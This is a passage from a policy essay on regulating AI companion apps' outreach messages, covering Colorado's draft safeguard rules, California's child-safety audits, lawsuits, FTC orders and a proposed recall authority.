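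1. The operator periodically tests its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors. The tests should cover "expressions of loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress to encourage continued engagement".
2. The safeguards still work after a model update, a new feature or a change to the safety systems.
3. The operator monitors the service effectively and acts on users' reports.
4. It promptly fixes weaknesses that testing or real incidents reveal.

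The second factor matters for outreach because a new model may bring back wording that the operator removed from the old one. None of the four factors covers whether the operator still messages people who have opted out, so an operator could do well on all of them with a broken suppression list.

The draft deals with rewards separately. The department may consider whether points given at unpredictable intervals raised a minor's "return frequency" when deciding whether an operator used them to increase engagement. A holdout experiment would measure that frequency. The draft counts login streaks among the possible rewards, but it might not cover fixed daily coins like Linky's because users can predict them.

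Operators must also report to the attorney general every year. The law lets the office demand any further figures it needs to judge whether safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office could therefore ask how many messages went to users who had opted out. The draft's smallest reporting tier is "fewer than 500,000" monthly users, with no lower limit, so even a service the size of Seewa AI might have to report if it operates in Colorado.

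The final rules may differ from the August proposal. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses need at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that such a statement is not binding. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. If the attorney general's office keeps to its stated focus, an accidental mailing like Sky's would probably go unpunished at first.

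Tobey and colleagues point out that regulators elsewhere may still use Colorado's factors, because no other state with a companion law has published comparable guidance.

### California's audits and their gaps

Adam's Law requires an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029 or before a companion's public release, whichever is later. It requires further audits every two years and before any substantial change that the operator's own risk assessment links to greater risk for children. The chaptered text on GovBuddy gives auditors access to all the documents they reasonably need. The auditors must describe the operator's controls, including those for the default on push notifications, and the tests of whether its protections work.

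An auditor could use that access to inspect message logs and scheduler settings. The operator may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and users' privacy, but could make it hard to compare millions of log entries with an exclusion list unless the operator provides a computer for the work.

The public will see only a high-level summary on the operator's website. The attorney general gets a fuller summary and can request the whole report "for cause", but must keep it confidential. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier version of the bill in July 2026. That version would have required annual audits and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. Business groups had objected that there were too few AI auditors and that audits could expose sensitive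 information (CalChamber, 2026).

Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, which probably excludes most companion specialists. Consumers had spent less than half that amount in total on all the companion apps that Appfigures tracked. The audits will therefore mostly cover large technology companies whose companions are a small part of their business, and only if they admit children. Outside test accounts may be the only regular check on the smaller operators.

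### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

In a lawsuit, an American court can order a company to hand over relevant logs that an outside auditor cannot get. California's first companion AI law, SB 243, lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but it doesn't limit outreach. Adam's Law does limit outreach to children, but families can sue only over actual harm.

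Claimants may do better by arguing that the product's design is defective. *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief (Bernstein, 2026), reports that a jury in March 2026 found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor, in a case based on design, not speech. A claimant could try the same argument against a scheduler that concentrates its messages on attached users. One social media verdict is limited support for that argument, and the claimant would still have to show that the messages caused the harm.

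The Federal Trade Commission can investigate without waiting for an injured user. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companions for harm to children. It used a power meant for studies, so it was not accusing anyone of breaking the law, but it could use such answers to decide where to look for violations.

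The FTC's order against Match Group is a less useful precedent than the "someone likes you" notifications suggest, because none of the remedies that Chen and Hiniker list limits how often a service may write to someone who has left. Those remedies are limits on deceptive advertising, clearer disclosures and easier cancellation of subscriptions. A similar order could require a companion operator to disclose who was writing but still allow the character to send "I miss you" every day.

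### A licence or a recall

The Gambling Commission decided on Sky's penalty less than four months after the emails went out. It could move that quickly partly because Sky held a licence. Under the Gambling Act 2005, a licensee that breaks one of the Commission's social responsibility codes also breaks a condition of its licence, and the Commission can impose the fine itself. The Commission did not have to show that any recipient had placed a bet.

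Bernstein proposes a different model, based on how governments regulate medicines and cars. Companies would have to show that a companion was safe before launching it, and an authority could recall unsafe companions already on the market. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that companies act because the regulator could force them to. A recalled companion could return to the market once its operator had fixed it.

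Carmakers already carry out some recalls by sending a software update to the car, and Bernstein suggests doing the same with companions. This approach suits outreach well. A companion operator may not need an update, because its message scheduler usually runs on its own servers. It could switch off outreach within minutes while users kept their characters and chat histories. Recalling the whole product would be much riskier, because users have reported grief when companies changed or closed their companions.

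Approval before launch is harder to justify. Bernstein would require companies to show that a companion does not encourage excessive use or displace human relationships. Few could do so on current evidence, since even the large trials lasted only four weeks. Large companies could perhaps pay for longer trials, but a lone developer like Campo could not. A licence that only required operators to register, keep logs and follow rules on outreach would be easier to get, though someone would still have to find operators who never applied.

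To deal with operators based abroad, Bernstein proposes making Apple and Google remove rule-breaking companions from their American stores. That would not stop a website from sending email, but the brief also mentions pressuring payment processors, as the United States has done to fight online gambling. This could work against a site that sells subscriptions.

A recall authority also needs to learn when something is wrong. Bernstein would make companies report harmful effects and changes in use, such as rising hours with a companion. The brief answers the objection that this is a burden by arguing that companies already collect such data for their own purposes. That is fair for message counts and visits, which are already on the operator's servers, but less so for regret and wellbeing, which operators would have to start measuring.

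No American agency yet has the power to recall an AI companion. Bernstein suggests giving it to the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, without choosing among them. The regulator would need a written standard for outreach, because nobody has established how many messages make a companion unsafe. A broken suppression list would be simpler to handle, because the regulator could compare two lists and order the operator to stop sending messages until it fixed the fault, without first deciding whether companions are good for people.

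Such an order would also cut off users who had asked for messages, some of whom may depend on them. It should therefore cover only the faulty channel where possible, leave scheduled reminders running, and end as soon as the operator passes a new test.
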